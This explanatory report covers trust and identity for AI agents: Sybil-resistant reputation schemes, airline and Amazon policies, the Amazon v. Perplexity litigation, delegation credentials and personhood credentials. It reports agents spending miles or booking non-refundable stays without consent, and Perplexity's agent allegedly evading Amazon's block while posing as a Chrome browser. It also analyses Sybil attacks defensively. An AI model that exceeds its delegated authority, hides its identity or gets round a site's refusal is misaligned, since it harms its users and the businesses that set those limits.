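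Zhang and colleagues tested AgentValve on a local simulation of Ethereum. They built a network of 1,055 participants and 1,628 links from real Ethereum transactions and added up to 10,000 fake accounts. AgentValve kept the amount at risk within the limit, but under two rules based on total positive feedback, the amount grew in proportion to the number of fake accounts. The limit follows from a mathematical proof, so the tests mainly show that the software enforces it.

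The more informative result is that AgentValve refused many ordinary payments. Even with the loosest settings tested on that network, it approved only 50 of 100 sample payments. In 44 cases, the two parties had too little trust between them whatever the settings. In larger artificial networks with more links, it approved nearly all payments when the limits on chains were looser, but those networks show what might happen in a mature market rather than in today's.

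AgentValve starts with a set of accounts that everyone assumes to be honest, a trusted body of the kind that Douceur's theorem makes hard to avoid. A new seller who wants $10 of trust from one of these accounts pays a non-refundable $10 fee. Splitting the fee among a hundred fake accounts buys no additional trust, but honest newcomers pay the same fee as fraudsters. New buyers don't pay this fee and can make a first payment to any seller whom one of the starting accounts trusts for that amount.

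### Anduin and payments that buyers have already made

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a buyer's past payments as the starting point for trust and needs no new ratings or deposits. The system finds other buyers who have paid the same sellers and recommends other sellers those buyers use.

Suppose a homeowner's agent has paid a weather service $4 and has never used marlow_7. One other buyer has paid $8 to each of them, and a second has paid $1 to each. In one version of Anduin, each buyer adds the smallest of three amounts to marlow_7's score: what the homeowner's agent paid the weather service, what the buyer paid the weather service, and what the buyer paid marlow_7. The first buyer adds 4 and the second adds 1, for a score of 5. The version that performed best pools the trust the two buyers draw from the homeowner's payment, which raises the score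 to 8.

marlow_7's agency could invent buyers that pay marlow_7, since it would get that money back. But the fake buyers would also have to pay the weather service, which the agency doesn't control. Ramji and colleagues proved that an attacker's score cannot exceed the amount it has paid to outside sellers, however many fake buyers it creates. The attacker does at least receive whatever those sellers provide in return.

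The proof assumes that the attacker controls none of the sellers the buyer has already used, but that assumption may be easy to break. If the agency runs a second agent that has honestly sold the homeowner's agent something for $1, the agency can send fake buyers to that agent instead of the weather service. In both versions described above, each fake buyer could then add up to $1 to marlow_7's score, and the agency would lose only the transaction fees. A stricter version would limit the total gain to $1, but it was much worse at picking the right seller.

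Ramji and colleagues collected 66 million x402 payments worth $6.1 million, made on 16 blockchains between 23 March and 26 August 2026. They used payments up to 21 June to predict which seller each buyer would pay next, among sellers that buyer had not paid before. They could include only 813 of 136,646 buyers, because most did not buy again within 30 days and few of the rest tried an established seller that was new to them.

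With payments weighted by their value plus fees, the best version of Anduin ranked the right seller first for 22.8% of these buyers, compared with 23.2% for an ordinary recommendation rule that counted shared customers. But in simulated attacks, getting a fake seller to first place for all 813 buyers cost $8,259 under Anduin, or 20% of everything those buyers had spent, compared with $358 under the ordinary rule. An attacker could still choose cheaper targets. Reaching first place for only the biggest spender, who had spent $12,612, cost $291.

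The test measured only whether Anduin could predict purchases. A seller that did poor work could still rank highly if buyers kept paying it.

Anduin costs buyers less than AgentValve, whose approval of a simple payment would cost between $0.04 and $0.21 on Ethereum. The median payment in Ramji and colleagues' data was one cent. But Anduin can't recommend sellers to a buyer with no payment history. It also can't score a new seller for a buyer until someone who has bought from one of the same sellers as that buyer also pays the new one. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start with a list of approved sellers, so somebody would have to decide which sellers to approve.

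## Airlines and shops facing agents that act for customers

AgentValve and Anduin help strangers decide whether to trade. An airline has its customers' names, card details and booking histories, but it may not know who is giving the instructions once a customer gives her login to an AI agent.

Biometric Update's *Indicio*, a report on a webinar by a company that sells digital credentials, gives the example of a traveller named Sarah who lets her household's AI assistant log in to her frequent flyer account to monitor fares. One night the assistant spends 120,000 miles without her consent. Her husband, Tom, may have prompted this by asking the assistant about a flight, or a thief may have taken over the account. The airline can see only that somebody with a valid login spent the miles.

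Before agents, if Sarah told the airline she hadn't made a booking, it usually meant someone had stolen her password. Now it could also mean that Tom gave the order or that the agent misunderstood her. The airline might refund Sarah for a theft, but it has less reason to refund her for a family misunderstanding.

### What United, Delta and Amazon decided

On 11 November 2026, United Airlines announced it would block personal AI agents it had not authorised. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* quotes United's warning that sharing logins with such agents can expose sensitive information and lead to unintended purchases or use of miles. United also said an agent could break federal rules at check-in, where passengers must personally confirm that their bags contain no banned items.

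The ban covers travel agencies and booking sites as well as United's own website and app. Customers may still use AI to plan trips and compare fares, but a person has to complete the checkout. Colhoun's *United Airlines Blocks Unauthorized Third-Party AI Bookings* reports that United's contract with passengers now lets it cancel agent-managed bookings without notice, though it will honour those made before 11 November. Yeni Şafak's *United Airlines restricts third-party AI agents over data risks* adds that United plans to tell customers where to get help if an agent does something they did not intend.

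United probably has other motives besides security. Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* quotes the airline's chief executive, Scott Kirby, as saying, "I don't want to create another middleman." An aviation analyst told CBS News that flight searches cost airlines money and that United would want to avoid paying for a surge of them.

Delta allows agents to book through a customer's authenticated account but holds the customer responsible for overseeing and authorising what the agents do. Under that policy, Sarah would probably bear the loss if her agent had misunderstood her or obeyed Tom. She would have a better case for a refund if a thief had given the order, but Delta would find it no easier than United to tell whether that had happened.

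Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, on 20 September 2026, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amazon's position that such applications should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' logins. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. That partly answers the complaint about logins, but not the complaint that Amazon can't tell when Muse is visiting.

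Amazon also objects that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages, so it, like United, has a commercial reason to keep them out. Other companies have decided they gain more by letting agents in. Walmart has partnered with Muse, and Southwest lets ChatGPT users view its flights.

Few purchases depend on these policies so far. Uber handled 320 million trips and deliveries in the week of Halloween 2026. Agents placed 500 of the food orders and booked four of the rides, or about one transaction in 635,000.

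A ban is also hard to enforce against an agent that controls the customer's own browser, because its requests look like the customer's. Agents that identify themselves are the easiest to block, so a ban gives the others a reason to stay hidden. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is largely about an agent that, according to Amazon, did not identify itself.

### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. According to Amazon's complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon told Perplexity that agents had to act transparently in its store and that Comet's agent was not permitted there. Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity allegedly released an update that got around it.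 Amazon also alleges that Comet disguised its agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon's lawyer demanded in a letter of 31 October 2025 that Perplexity stop, and Amazon sued in November.

Perplexity replied that customers' logins stayed on their own devices and that people had the right to choose their own AI. It also accused Amazon of caring mainly about advertising, since an agent doesn't look at adverts.

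In March 2026, a federal judge temporarily barred Perplexity's Comet agent from Amazon, finding strong evidence that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against accessing computers without permission. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned that order on 4 August. The court described how the agent takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site. Because the agent also needs the user's direction, the court concluded that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", as quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Amazon was therefore unlikely to win its claims under that Act or a similar Californian law.

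Neither Amazon nor Perplexity has won the case. The appeals court left its decision in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026) reports that on 1 December the trial judge removed parts of that complaint but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed.

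Perplexity has the better argument about computer-crime law. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) summarises a brief that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union filed, warning that Amazon's interpretation would deter journalists and researchers who use automated tools to study websites. But a customer's right to choose an agent does not entitle the agent to pass as her browser. The August ruling also did not require Amazon to admit agents, and Amazon blocked Muse less than seven weeks later. Muse's users saw a message that the agent's access violated conditions of use they had agreed to as customers.

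### Signing a request and proving a delegation

An agent willing to identify itself needs a way to do so that others cannot copy. Web Bot Auth, a set of draft standards at the Internet Engineering Task Force (the body that develops internet protocols), lets an agent sign its requests to websites. Suppose the company that runs Sarah's agent wants it to identify itself to her airline.

1. The company creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a standard address on its own website.
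2. When the agent requests a page from the airline, its software adds a signature made with the private key. The signature covers the airline's domain name, the time of signing and an expiry time. The request also indicates which key the software used and where to find the public one.
3. The airline's server looks up the public key and checks that it matches the signature, that the signature has not expired and that the software made it for this airline's site. Somebody who copied the signature could not use it at another airline or after it expired.

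The airline now knows that the request came from someone with the company's private key. It still does not know whether the agent is working for Sarah or what she has allowed it to do, so the agent also needs a delegation credential.

4. Sarah already has a digital credential from her bank, her government or the airline. She uses it to sign a statement that the agent with a particular key may search for fares on her behalf until 31 December, may not spend miles and may not pass its authority to another agent.
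5. The agent presents this statement with its request and signs with its own key to prove that it is the agent the statement names.
6. The airline checks who issued Sarah's credential and whether anyone has altered or revoked the statement. It then compares the request with the limits.

The airline would refuse to redeem the 120,000 miles, whether the order came from Tom, a thief or a mistake by the agent. But if Sarah had let the agent spend up to 50,000 miles, Tom could have had the agent book a 45,000-mile flight, and every check would have passed. The credential limits what Sarah can lose, but it doesn't show who instructed the agent.

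Mastercard's Verifiable Intent uses a similar chain for card payments. The card's issuer vouches for the cardholder's key, the cardholder signs her limits and names the agent's key, and the agent signs for the particular purchase. Mastercard also runs Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026 for some Commonwealth Bank and Westpac cards. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, Agent Pay lets the shop, the shop's bank and the card's issuer recognise that an agent made the purchase.

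Trevor Butterworth of Indicio argues that Verifiable Intent and AP2, a similar protocol from Google, deal with authorisation but do not independently establish the real-world identity of the person behind the agent. This gap matters less to a shop selling a kettle, which mostly needs to know that the card's issuer will pay, than to an airline, which also has to know who will board. Indicio sells credentials that would fill the gap, so it has an interest in making it seem large.

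The two kinds of signature help with different questions:

| Question | Signed web request | Delegation credential |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a person or a program? | Suggests a program, but an unsigned request could come from either | Names an agent as the party acting |
| Who is behind it? | The operator that published the key | The principal, if the issuer checked who she was |
| Is it the same party as before? | The same key, perhaps with a new model or new instructions | The same principal, if the site can recognise her credential |
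| How many of these accounts are one party? | Does not show this, since one operator can create many keys | Shows this only if each principal has a single credential that the site can recognise |
| What is it authorised to do? | Does not show this | The permitted acts, their limits and the expiry date |

### Why a signed agent can still misbehave

Meta employees who tested Muse complained that it had booked a non-refundable Airbnb without permission, according to internal chats that Reuters obtained. Meta called the problems in those chats "isolated incidents". A delegation credential would have prevented the booking only if the credential's limits had excluded it. Suppose Sarah allows her agent to spend up to $800 on a hotel in Lisbon, and it books a non-refundable $700 room for the wrong week. Both signatures are valid, and the purchase is within her limits unless she also specified the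 dates.

Sarah could set narrower limits, but an agent that needs approval for every detail saves her little time. As a compromise, the World Bank advises requiring a person's confirmation for high-risk acts and using plain language on consent screens. The airline could then let the agent search freely but ask Sarah to approve anything non-refundable.

A thief who takes control of an agent can also use its keys. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* quotes William Zhang of the World Bank, who compares running a group of agents to hosting a party for teenagers. Checking who they are at the door does not stop them from wrecking the house, so somebody still has to watch what they do.

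### Tracing endorsements to one principal

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a framework the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, includes an example called "Manufacturing a trusted counterparty". In this Sybil attack, a stranger registers many identities that vouch for one another. An agent that checks the stranger's reputation sees what appear to be many satisfied customers and goes ahead with the deal.

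The framework's main remedy is principal binding, which lets others check who is responsible for each agent. For example, if 38 of marlow_7's 40 endorsements come from agents that belong to its own advertising agency, the reputation system can use principal binding to detect this and count only the other two.

The agency could get round this by inventing people for its agents to represent. The framework therefore also recommends giving each person at most one root credential, on which all of that person's agents would depend. This again requires a trusted issuer that can refuse to give anyone a second one. Even then, the agency could pay real people to let its agents use their credentials, although paying 38 people would cost it more than opening 38 accounts.

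Behavioural detection looks for signs that several identities share an owner, much as online marketplaces look for fake reviews. If 38 agents registered in the same hour and all praised marlow_7 in similar words, the site could investigate them without knowing who owned any of them. In the framework, this is a recovery measure, which limits the damage once the false identities exist. Unlike principal binding, it does not need the attacker's cooperation, but the evidence is only statistical, and an attacker who learns which signs the site looks for can vary them.

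Banks also use behavioural detection. Biometric Update's *AI agent identity takes shape across fraud detection and access controls* describes a BioCatch product that looks for signs of software, such as artificial keystrokes or clicks, during a customer's banking session. LexisNexis Risk Solutions sells a "know your agent" service, named after the "know your customer" checks that banks must make. The service is meant to show whom an agent acts for, whether it has permission and whether its behaviour fits that permission, so that a business can approve, question or reject the transaction. These are the vendors' own descriptions, and they don't include error rates.

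Error rates matter because most transactions by agents are probably legitimate. Suppose an airline gets 100,000 bookings from agents in a month, of which 100 are unwanted. A detector that catches 90% of the unwanted bookings and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would raise 90 correct alarms and 1,998 false ones. Blocking every flagged booking would anger about 22 customers for each one it protected. Messaging customers to ask whether they meant to book would be much less harmful and would probably have saved Sarah's miles.

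### Who pays for an unwanted purchase

US rules on unauthorised purchases predate AI agents. Federal law generally limits a credit cardholder's liability to $50 if the person who used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority to do so. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's own conduct gives others good reason to believe that someone is acting for her. If Sarah gave her agent the card so that it could shop, a bank could argue that the agent had apparent authority even when it bought the wrong thing.

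The rules for debit cards and bank transfers protect Sarah less. If a customer gives someone her card or password, that person's payments generally do not count as unauthorised until she tells the bank that the person may no longer use it. It is unclear how courts would apply this to an agent, which is not a person. They might treat the agent as a tool and its payments as Sarah's own, which would leave her no better off.

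These protections cover cards and bank accounts but not air miles, so Sarah would mainly depend on the airline's terms. She also could not get out of a purchase just because no human had reviewed it. Most US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets software form a binding contract even if nobody was aware of what it did. The Ninth Circuit's finding that the user is the one who accesses Amazon may encourage sellers to hold users responsible for purchases too, but the court was interpreting computer-crime law and did not decide who pays.

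A delegation credential would make some of these disputes easier to settle. The seller would find it hard to argue that an agent seemed to have permission if it exceeded limits the seller could have checked, and the customer would find it hard to deny giving permission if the agent stayed within them. The hotel room for the wrong week would still be a dispute between Sarah and the company that runs her agent. The company is better able than she is to prevent such mistakes, which is an argument for making it pay, but she could recover the money only if its terms or the law gave her a claim.

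A thief's purchases are different, since the thief had no permission. But Sarah may have to prove that there was a thief, and an airline that sees only a valid login can't help her do that. Proving it would be easier if the agent had its own key, because the airline's records would then show whether the order came through the agent or from somebody who logged in separately.

### Where public standards stand

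In a webinar on 11 November 2026, Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank assessed how well existing identity systems could support agents that deal with government services. She rated them strong at authenticating the person who approves an action, partial at establishing on whose behalf an agent acts, and weak at proving that someone may represent a company. Checking that a specific action falls within the agent's authority was still "to be built". Sarah's airline has the same problem. It could authenticate her login but could not check whether her agent had permission to spend her miles.

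Eichholtzer said that every grant of authority should record:

- the principal, whoever granted the authority and whoever will use it
- the permitted acts, their limits and whether several people must act jointly
- how long the grant lasts and whether it is still valid
- whether the recipient may pass the authority on

The person who authorizes an agent may not be the person it acts for, as when a parent lets an agent act for a child. Eichholtzer also recommended that agents have their own temporary credentials and never use a citizen's login.

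In July 2026, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that sets technical standards, launched a focus group on identity for people and agents with the backing of 54 governments. The group cannot issue binding standards. It collects examples of how governments use agents and passes its reports to standards bodies such as the ITU's own security group. The security group's work items on agents have grown from eight to 25 in a year. The focus group scheduled its first in-person meeting for 30 November in Paris, so standards based on its work will probably take a while.

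The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has issued a concept paper on agent identity and a summary of the responses. Its approach is to apply existing identity and authorisation standards to agents. China has its own agent standard, and the chair of the ITU's security group named China, Korea, the EU and the US as places where regulators are already acting. Separate national standards could leave an agent with credentials that are valid at home but that a foreign airline does not accept. Digital identity for people has had this problem for years, and the focus group's co-chair, Debora Comparin, said the group aims to avoid repeating it.

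### Tracking customers and excluding small developers

The simplest way to check agents would be a central list of approved ones. An airline could look up Sarah's agent before each booking, and the list's operator could cut off a hijacked agent everywhere at once. But the operator would also see every booking she made and could charge for each check. If the list went offline, her agent would stop working. Giving an agent one key to use on every site creates a similar privacy problem, because the sites could compare records and track its owner across them.

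Small developers may also struggle to get identities for their agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that companies can issue identities to agents on their own platforms but have no incentive to do so for agents they do not control. A hobbyist who runs an OpenClaw agent on her own computer has no such company to issue it an identity. If airlines accept only agents from a few large companies, she can't use hers with them, however carefully she has set it up.

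Web Bot Auth partly answers this objection because anyone with a website can publish a public key there. But each airline decides which keys to accept and may have no reason to trust an unknown developer's key. The framework cites Let's Encrypt, which made encrypted websites nearly universal by issuing free certificates automatically. According to the framework, agents have no equivalent, and no organisation has the standing or funding to create one. A free issuer for agents would also have to decide what to certify. Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls a web address, which an airline could already learn from Web Bot Auth.

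Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, argue against central issuers for a different reason. No single registrar could keep up with agents that people can copy or retire within moments, on many platforms that do not trust one another. They propose that each agent create its own identifier from a cryptographic key and link it to a responsible person through a delegation that expires. A hobbyist would then not have to apply to anyone for an identifier. But they also assume that attackers can register valid identifiers at negligible cost, so an airline would learn little from an identifier without the link to a person.

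The reply to the tracking objection is a signed credential that the airline can check without contacting whoever issued it. By contrast, Finland's Suomi.fi service lets other services check in real time whether one person may act for another, so Suomi.fi is involved in every check. Indicio's design also lets Sarah disclose only what a task requires and gives her agent a separate connection to each business, so businesses can't use those connections to match their records.

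These protections can keep an airline from finding out that Sarah has withdrawn her agent's permission, if the airline never contacts the issuer. Current systems often deal with this by making credentials expire quickly, but then a long-running agent has to keep renewing them. And if sites can't link an agent's identities, they can't combine their records of it or recognise that several endorsements come from one principal. A site could still keep its own record if each person had one unchanging pseudonym there, which a personhood credential could provide.

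Airlines and shops could also require less proof for lower-stakes requests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that organisations set their own rules for which unknown agents to deal with, at what stakes and after what checks. An airline might let any agent search for fares at a limited rate, require a signed request to hold a seat, and require a delegation credential before anyone spends Sarah's miles. The hobbyist's agent could then do most of its work without the airline's approval, and Sarah would have to prove her identity only when she had something to lose.

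## Personhood credentials that prove one person without naming them

A personhood credential lets someone prove to a website that she is a real person, and the same one as last time, without giving her name. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) draws on decades of research into anonymous credentials to propose them as a defence against deception by AI. The proposal relies on AI systems being unable to turn up in person or break modern cryptography.

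The issuer could be a government, a charity or a company. It must give each person at most one credential, and the credential must not let anyone trace what its holder does online, even if the issuer and the sites pool their records.

### One secret and a different tag at every site

Suppose Maya wants a credential from an issuer that accepts passports. The issuer checks that her passport is genuine and that nobody has enrolled with it before. Her phone creates a pair of matching keys, keeps the private key and sends the public key to the issuer, which adds it to a list. The issuer records that somebody has used this passport, but not which key on the list is hers.

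When Maya joins the solar forum, her phone must show that it holds a private key matching an entry on the list, without revealing which entry. It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A ring-shaped corridor with one entrance and a locked door at the far side illustrates how this works. Maya goes in and turns left or right, but the checker can't see which. The checker then calls out the side she must come back from. If she has a key to the door, she can always do it. If she doesn't, she succeeds only when she has already chosen that side, which is a one-in-two chance, so her chance of passing 20 rounds is about one in a million. The checker never sees her key and, if every enrolled person's key opens the door, can't tell whose key she used. The software uses calculations on the keys instead of a corridor.

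The forum also needs to check whether Maya already has an account. Her phone therefore calculates a tag, which cryptographers call a nullifier, from her secret and the identity of the site. In a toy version, every site has a number, and the phone raises it to the power of her secret, divides by 23 and uses the remainder as the tag. If her secret is 6 and the forum's number is 5, then 5⁶ is 15,625 and her tag at the forum is always 8. At a marketplace whose number is 7, her tag is always 4. With numbers this small, anyone could find her secret by trying all the possibilities, but real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to recover the secret or to tell that two tags came from the same secret. Her phone also has to prove that it calculated the tag from a secret on the issuer's list, because otherwise she could make up a secret.

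### One allowance for 300 agents

Agents have no body to check, so they can't hold personhood credentials themselves. Adler and colleagues suggest counting the person behind each agent instead. Each agent would present a proof from that person, and all of one person's agents would have the same tag at a given site.

Suppose the forum allows 20 comments a day per account, and an operator runs 300 agents for herself, each with its own account. Together they can post 6,000 comments a day. If the forum applies the limit to tags instead, all 300 agents share 20 comments a day, so each can post about once every 15 days. In a poll with 100 honest members that counts one vote per tag, the operator has one vote out of 101 instead of 300 out of 400. The forum doesn't need to know her name or work out which accounts write alike.

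Bans also last longer. If one agent sends a member a fraudulent offer, the forum can refuse the operator's tag, which shuts out her other 299 agents and any account she tries to open later. The tag is a modern form of the irreplaceable pseudonym that Friedman and Resnick proposed. On an auction site, the tag would show that the four agents bidding up an item belong to the same person.

These figures assume a single issuer. If the forum accepts credentials from three issuers, the operator can enrol with each and get three tags, which allow 60 comments a day. Adler and colleagues accept this because a single issuer would have too much power, and three identities are far less useful to a spammer than 300.

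The forum still can't tell the victim of the fraud whom to sue. Without a delegation credential, it also can't determine what the agent may do on its principal's behalf. Since an advertising agency isn't a person, one of its employees would have to use her own allowance for marlow_7.

### Banning someone without a name

A permanent tag lets the forum ban Maya, but it also connects everything she does there. That may be acceptable on a forum about inverters, but less so on one about an illness. Tsang, Kapadia and colleagues (2008) designed *Nymble* to block misbehaving visitors without giving them a lasting pseudonym. They designed it for networks such as Tor, which hides a visitor's internet address by passing her traffic through a series of relays. Websites usually block troublemakers by address, so many of them shut out all Tor users.

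Nymble gives Maya a series of tickets for each site, and each ticket is valid for a short period, such as five minutes. The tickets come from a chain of numbers. One function turns each number into the next, and another turns each number into a ticket. Both functions are easy to calculate but impractical to reverse, so the site can't link her tickets to one another.

If Maya posts spam at 10:00, the site sends her ticket to a separate service, the Nymble manager, which can find her place in the chain. The manager gives the site the number for the next period. The site can then calculate all her later tickets and refuse them, but it can't run the chain backwards, so her visits before 10:00 stay anonymous and unconnected. The block ends when a new chain starts after a fixed time, such as a day. A blacklist with 500 entries takes up only 17 kilobytes, according to the team's slides, *Nymble*.

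SyRA (Crites, Kiayias and Sarencheh, 2024) gives each person one lasting pseudonym per site, and nobody can connect a person's pseudonyms across sites. A site can block a pseudonym for as long as it likes. SyRA's issuer doesn't need to keep a record of who has enrolled, because it derives each key from an existing identifier, such as a passport number, and the same identifier always produces the same key.

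If Maya loses the phone that holds her key, an ordinary issuer that has kept no link between the key and her passport can't cancel it. Giving her a second key would let her escape any bans on the first, while refusing would lock her out. With SyRA, she could enrol again and get her old key back, but if someone had stolen the key, enrolling again would not give her a different one. The later version, *SyRA* (2025), also covers identities that are easy to guess, such as a nine-digit number, which has only a billion possibilities.

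### The Clear Human Web

Nymble and SyRA require visitors to have some credential already. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes getting one from the European Union's digital identity wallets, which every member state must offer free of charge by December 2026. Each wallet will hold a signed set of identity data that the rules require to be unique within the member state.

If Maya showed this data to every site she visits, the sites could recognise her and compare records. Each site would also have to register officially before it could ask for it. Porcelli's design therefore puts a single registered issuer between the wallet and the sites.

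1. Once a month, say, Maya's wallet shows the issuer that she holds valid identity data, without disclosing her name or other details. It also supplies a pseudonym that it created for this issuer.
2. Her browser sends the issuer a fixed number of disguised tokens. The issuer signs them without seeing them, as with Friedman and Resnick's carbon-paper envelope, so it can't recognise them later.
3. When she opens a participating site, her browser hands over one token. The site checks the issuer's signature and lets her read for a limited time.

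The token shows the site only that somebody with an identity document vouches for the browser. Maya may be reading the page herself, or she may have given the token to an agent, which the design deliberately allows. Search engines and other declared crawlers can identify themselves with signed requests instead. A site's publisher also gets a badge from an issuer. The badge proves that a person vouches for the web address, but not that the person wrote the content or that it is honest.

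Porcelli presents a design and a security analysis but does not report a trial. The tokens use Privacy Pass, a standard Cloudflare and Apple have already deployed, though its current issuers check for a genuine device or a solved puzzle rather than a person. The rules for registering an issuer apply only from 24 December 2026.

The version that would work with the first wallets is also much weaker than Adler and colleagues' proposal at counting people. If Maya opens 40 sites a day, she needs 1,200 tokens for a 30-day month, but she could use them all at the solar forum and look like 1,200 visitors. An operator with 300 agents could give each agent four tokens, and the forum couldn't tell that the agents belonged to one person. A user could also get more tokens by deleting a pseudonym and creating another, which the current wallet design allows.

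The forum also can't ban her for long. It can end a session, but she can return with her next token. Complaining to the issuer wouldn't help, because the issuer can't tell whose token it was. Porcelli eventually wants each person to have one pseudonym per site, calculated inside a zero-knowledge proof, so the forum could recognize her when she returns and refuse her. That depends on features the wallets don't have. The published proof method for wallets reveals at least one personal detail, and the EU's reference app doesn't enable the method.

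### World ID and its agents

World ID is already in use and comes closer to the arrangement in the 300-agent example. A device called the Orb scans a person's iris and turns the scan into an encrypted code. The holder can then give each site a zero-knowledge proof with a separate tag. World's own figures are 6 million sign-ups, announced in July 2024, and a more recent count of about 18 million verified people, which Porcelli cites.

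OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded Tools for Humanity, which led World ID's development. Adler and two of his co-authors worked at OpenAI, and someone at Tools for Humanity contributed ideas, though the paper says it does not endorse World ID.

Tools for Humanity has released a test version of AgentKit, which lets people delegate their World ID to agents. Biometric Update's *AI agents inspire Skynet comparisons with fresh skins, more responsibility* reports that World gives Moltbook, where a few people used large numbers of agents to promote particular cryptocurrencies, as an example of the problem it wants to solve. AgentKit works with x402 payments, and a site can ask for a payment, proof of a person or both. One person can register several agents, but U.Today's *World Launches AgentKit Beta to Bring Human Identity Verification to AI Agents* reports that sites can see that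 the agents belong to the same person. A site can therefore set one limit for all of them.

The Paypers' *Tools for Humanity launches AgentKit for AI agents* reports that the highest level of verification requires an Orb scan and that sites can still block users they think are acting in bad faith. Tools for Humanity's chief product officer compared the delegation to a power of attorney. World began offering similar tools to banks in October 2026, according to Singal's *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (2026).

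### Renting out a credential

One credential per person is a weak limit if people will sell theirs. Idena, an earlier system, met one of Douceur's conditions by making everyone take a test at the same time, so that nobody could take it twice. But people let others use their keys, often for little or no pay. Porcelli cites research by Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman that found 23 parties controlled at least 40% of Idena's accounts by May 2022. The tests had shown that the accounts belonged to different people, but not that those people acted independently.

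Limits on each site make renting credentials less attractive. If a forum allows one account per credential, someone who rents hers out can't have her own account there, and any ban on the renter also applies to her. Porcelli also cites a marketplace where AI agents hire people for tasks that include getting past login checks, at a median price of $25. If a credential cost that much to rent, 300 of them would cost $7,500, and the operator would have to replace each one that a forum banned. That would probably deter someone promoting a shop on a solar forum, but not a fraudster who expected to make $100,000.

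To discourage people from selling their credentials, issuers can make the credentials expire quickly or check periodically that the original holder still has them. Cryptographers have also designed tokens that expose the seller's secret to the buyer, so the seller risks losing more than she meant to sell. No standard includes these tokens yet.

### Depending on the issuer

About 850 million people have no official identity document, so an issuer that accepts only passports and similar papers would exclude them. The Clear Human Web would also exclude people from outside the EU who have no wallet, and anyone without a suitable device. A hostile government could withhold credentials from dissidents. Several issuers give people alternatives, but each extra issuer lets one operator obtain another identity. A site can reduce this problem by choosing issuers whose members rarely overlap, such as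 two states that each accept only their own residents.

An issuer could also sign credentials for people who do not exist. Sites would count these as real people until somebody noticed and the sites stopped accepting that issuer's credentials. Audits may help, but the cryptography can't, because it proves only that a key is on the issuer's list, not that the issuer checked anyone before adding it.

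Cryptography better protects Maya from an issuer and a site that work together to identify her, but they can still compare times. If she collects tokens from Porcelli's issuer at 9:00 and spends one at the forum at 9:01, and nobody else has collected any that morning, they can guess that the visitor was Maya. Collecting tokens well in advance makes that guess much harder. Her internet address could still identify her unless she uses Tor.

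Biometrics avoid the need for documents, since nearly everyone has an iris or a fingerprint to scan. But if someone steals a scan of Maya's iris, she can't replace it as she could a stolen passport. World says it stores the codes in encrypted pieces across several computers, and it has published the Orb's design. Outsiders can check the design for flaws, but they can't tell from it whether the Orb in a particular shop was built that way. By August 2024, several governments had investigated or restricted World's data collection, and some had since lifted their restrictions. Adler and colleagues reply that personhood credentials don't have to use biometrics, which answers the objection to the general idea but doesn't help someone whose bank accepts only World ID.

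### A person at enrolment and a program at the keyboard

A credential shows that a person enrolled, but it doesn't show that she is the one typing now. Maya could join a dating site with hers and let an agent write all her messages. Adler and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a site that bans agents would still have to look for signs of them, such as an account that is active at all hours.

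Proponents argue that personhood credentials limit the harm from deception. A swindler with one profile on a dating site can deceive far fewer people than one with 500, and loses access once the site catches him. This is a good argument for spam, fake reviews and rigged polls, where the harm depends on the number of accounts. It is much less help to someone who wants to know whether she has spent the past month writing to a person or an AI.

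### When an optional check becomes compulsory

Adler and colleagues expect credentials to work even if they are voluntary. People with trustworthy agents have a reason to verify them, so others will start to suspect the agents that remain unverified, a process economists call unravelling. But the same process puts pressure on honest people who would rather not enrol. If most members of a solar forum have a verified badge, readers may ignore advice from an electrician without one, even though no rule requires a badge.

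Sites could let everyone read and make ordinary posts, and ask for a credential only for extra privileges, such as voting or running agents. Adler and colleagues also warn that, without personhood credentials, sites overwhelmed by AI may demand identity documents, which reveal far more. Age checks can already require such documents in some US states, where a study cited by Porcelli found that one company handles the checks for over 60% of the sites that verify ages and often asks for face photos and government documents.

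Personhood credentials are clearly better than that, but many sites now check nothing, and a private, convenient check would give them less reason to avoid requiring one. Legislators or courts would have to set limits on such requirements. India's Supreme Court, for example, ruled that banks may not require customers to provide details from Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, to open an account.

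## The Reddit experiment and the duty to disclose a machine

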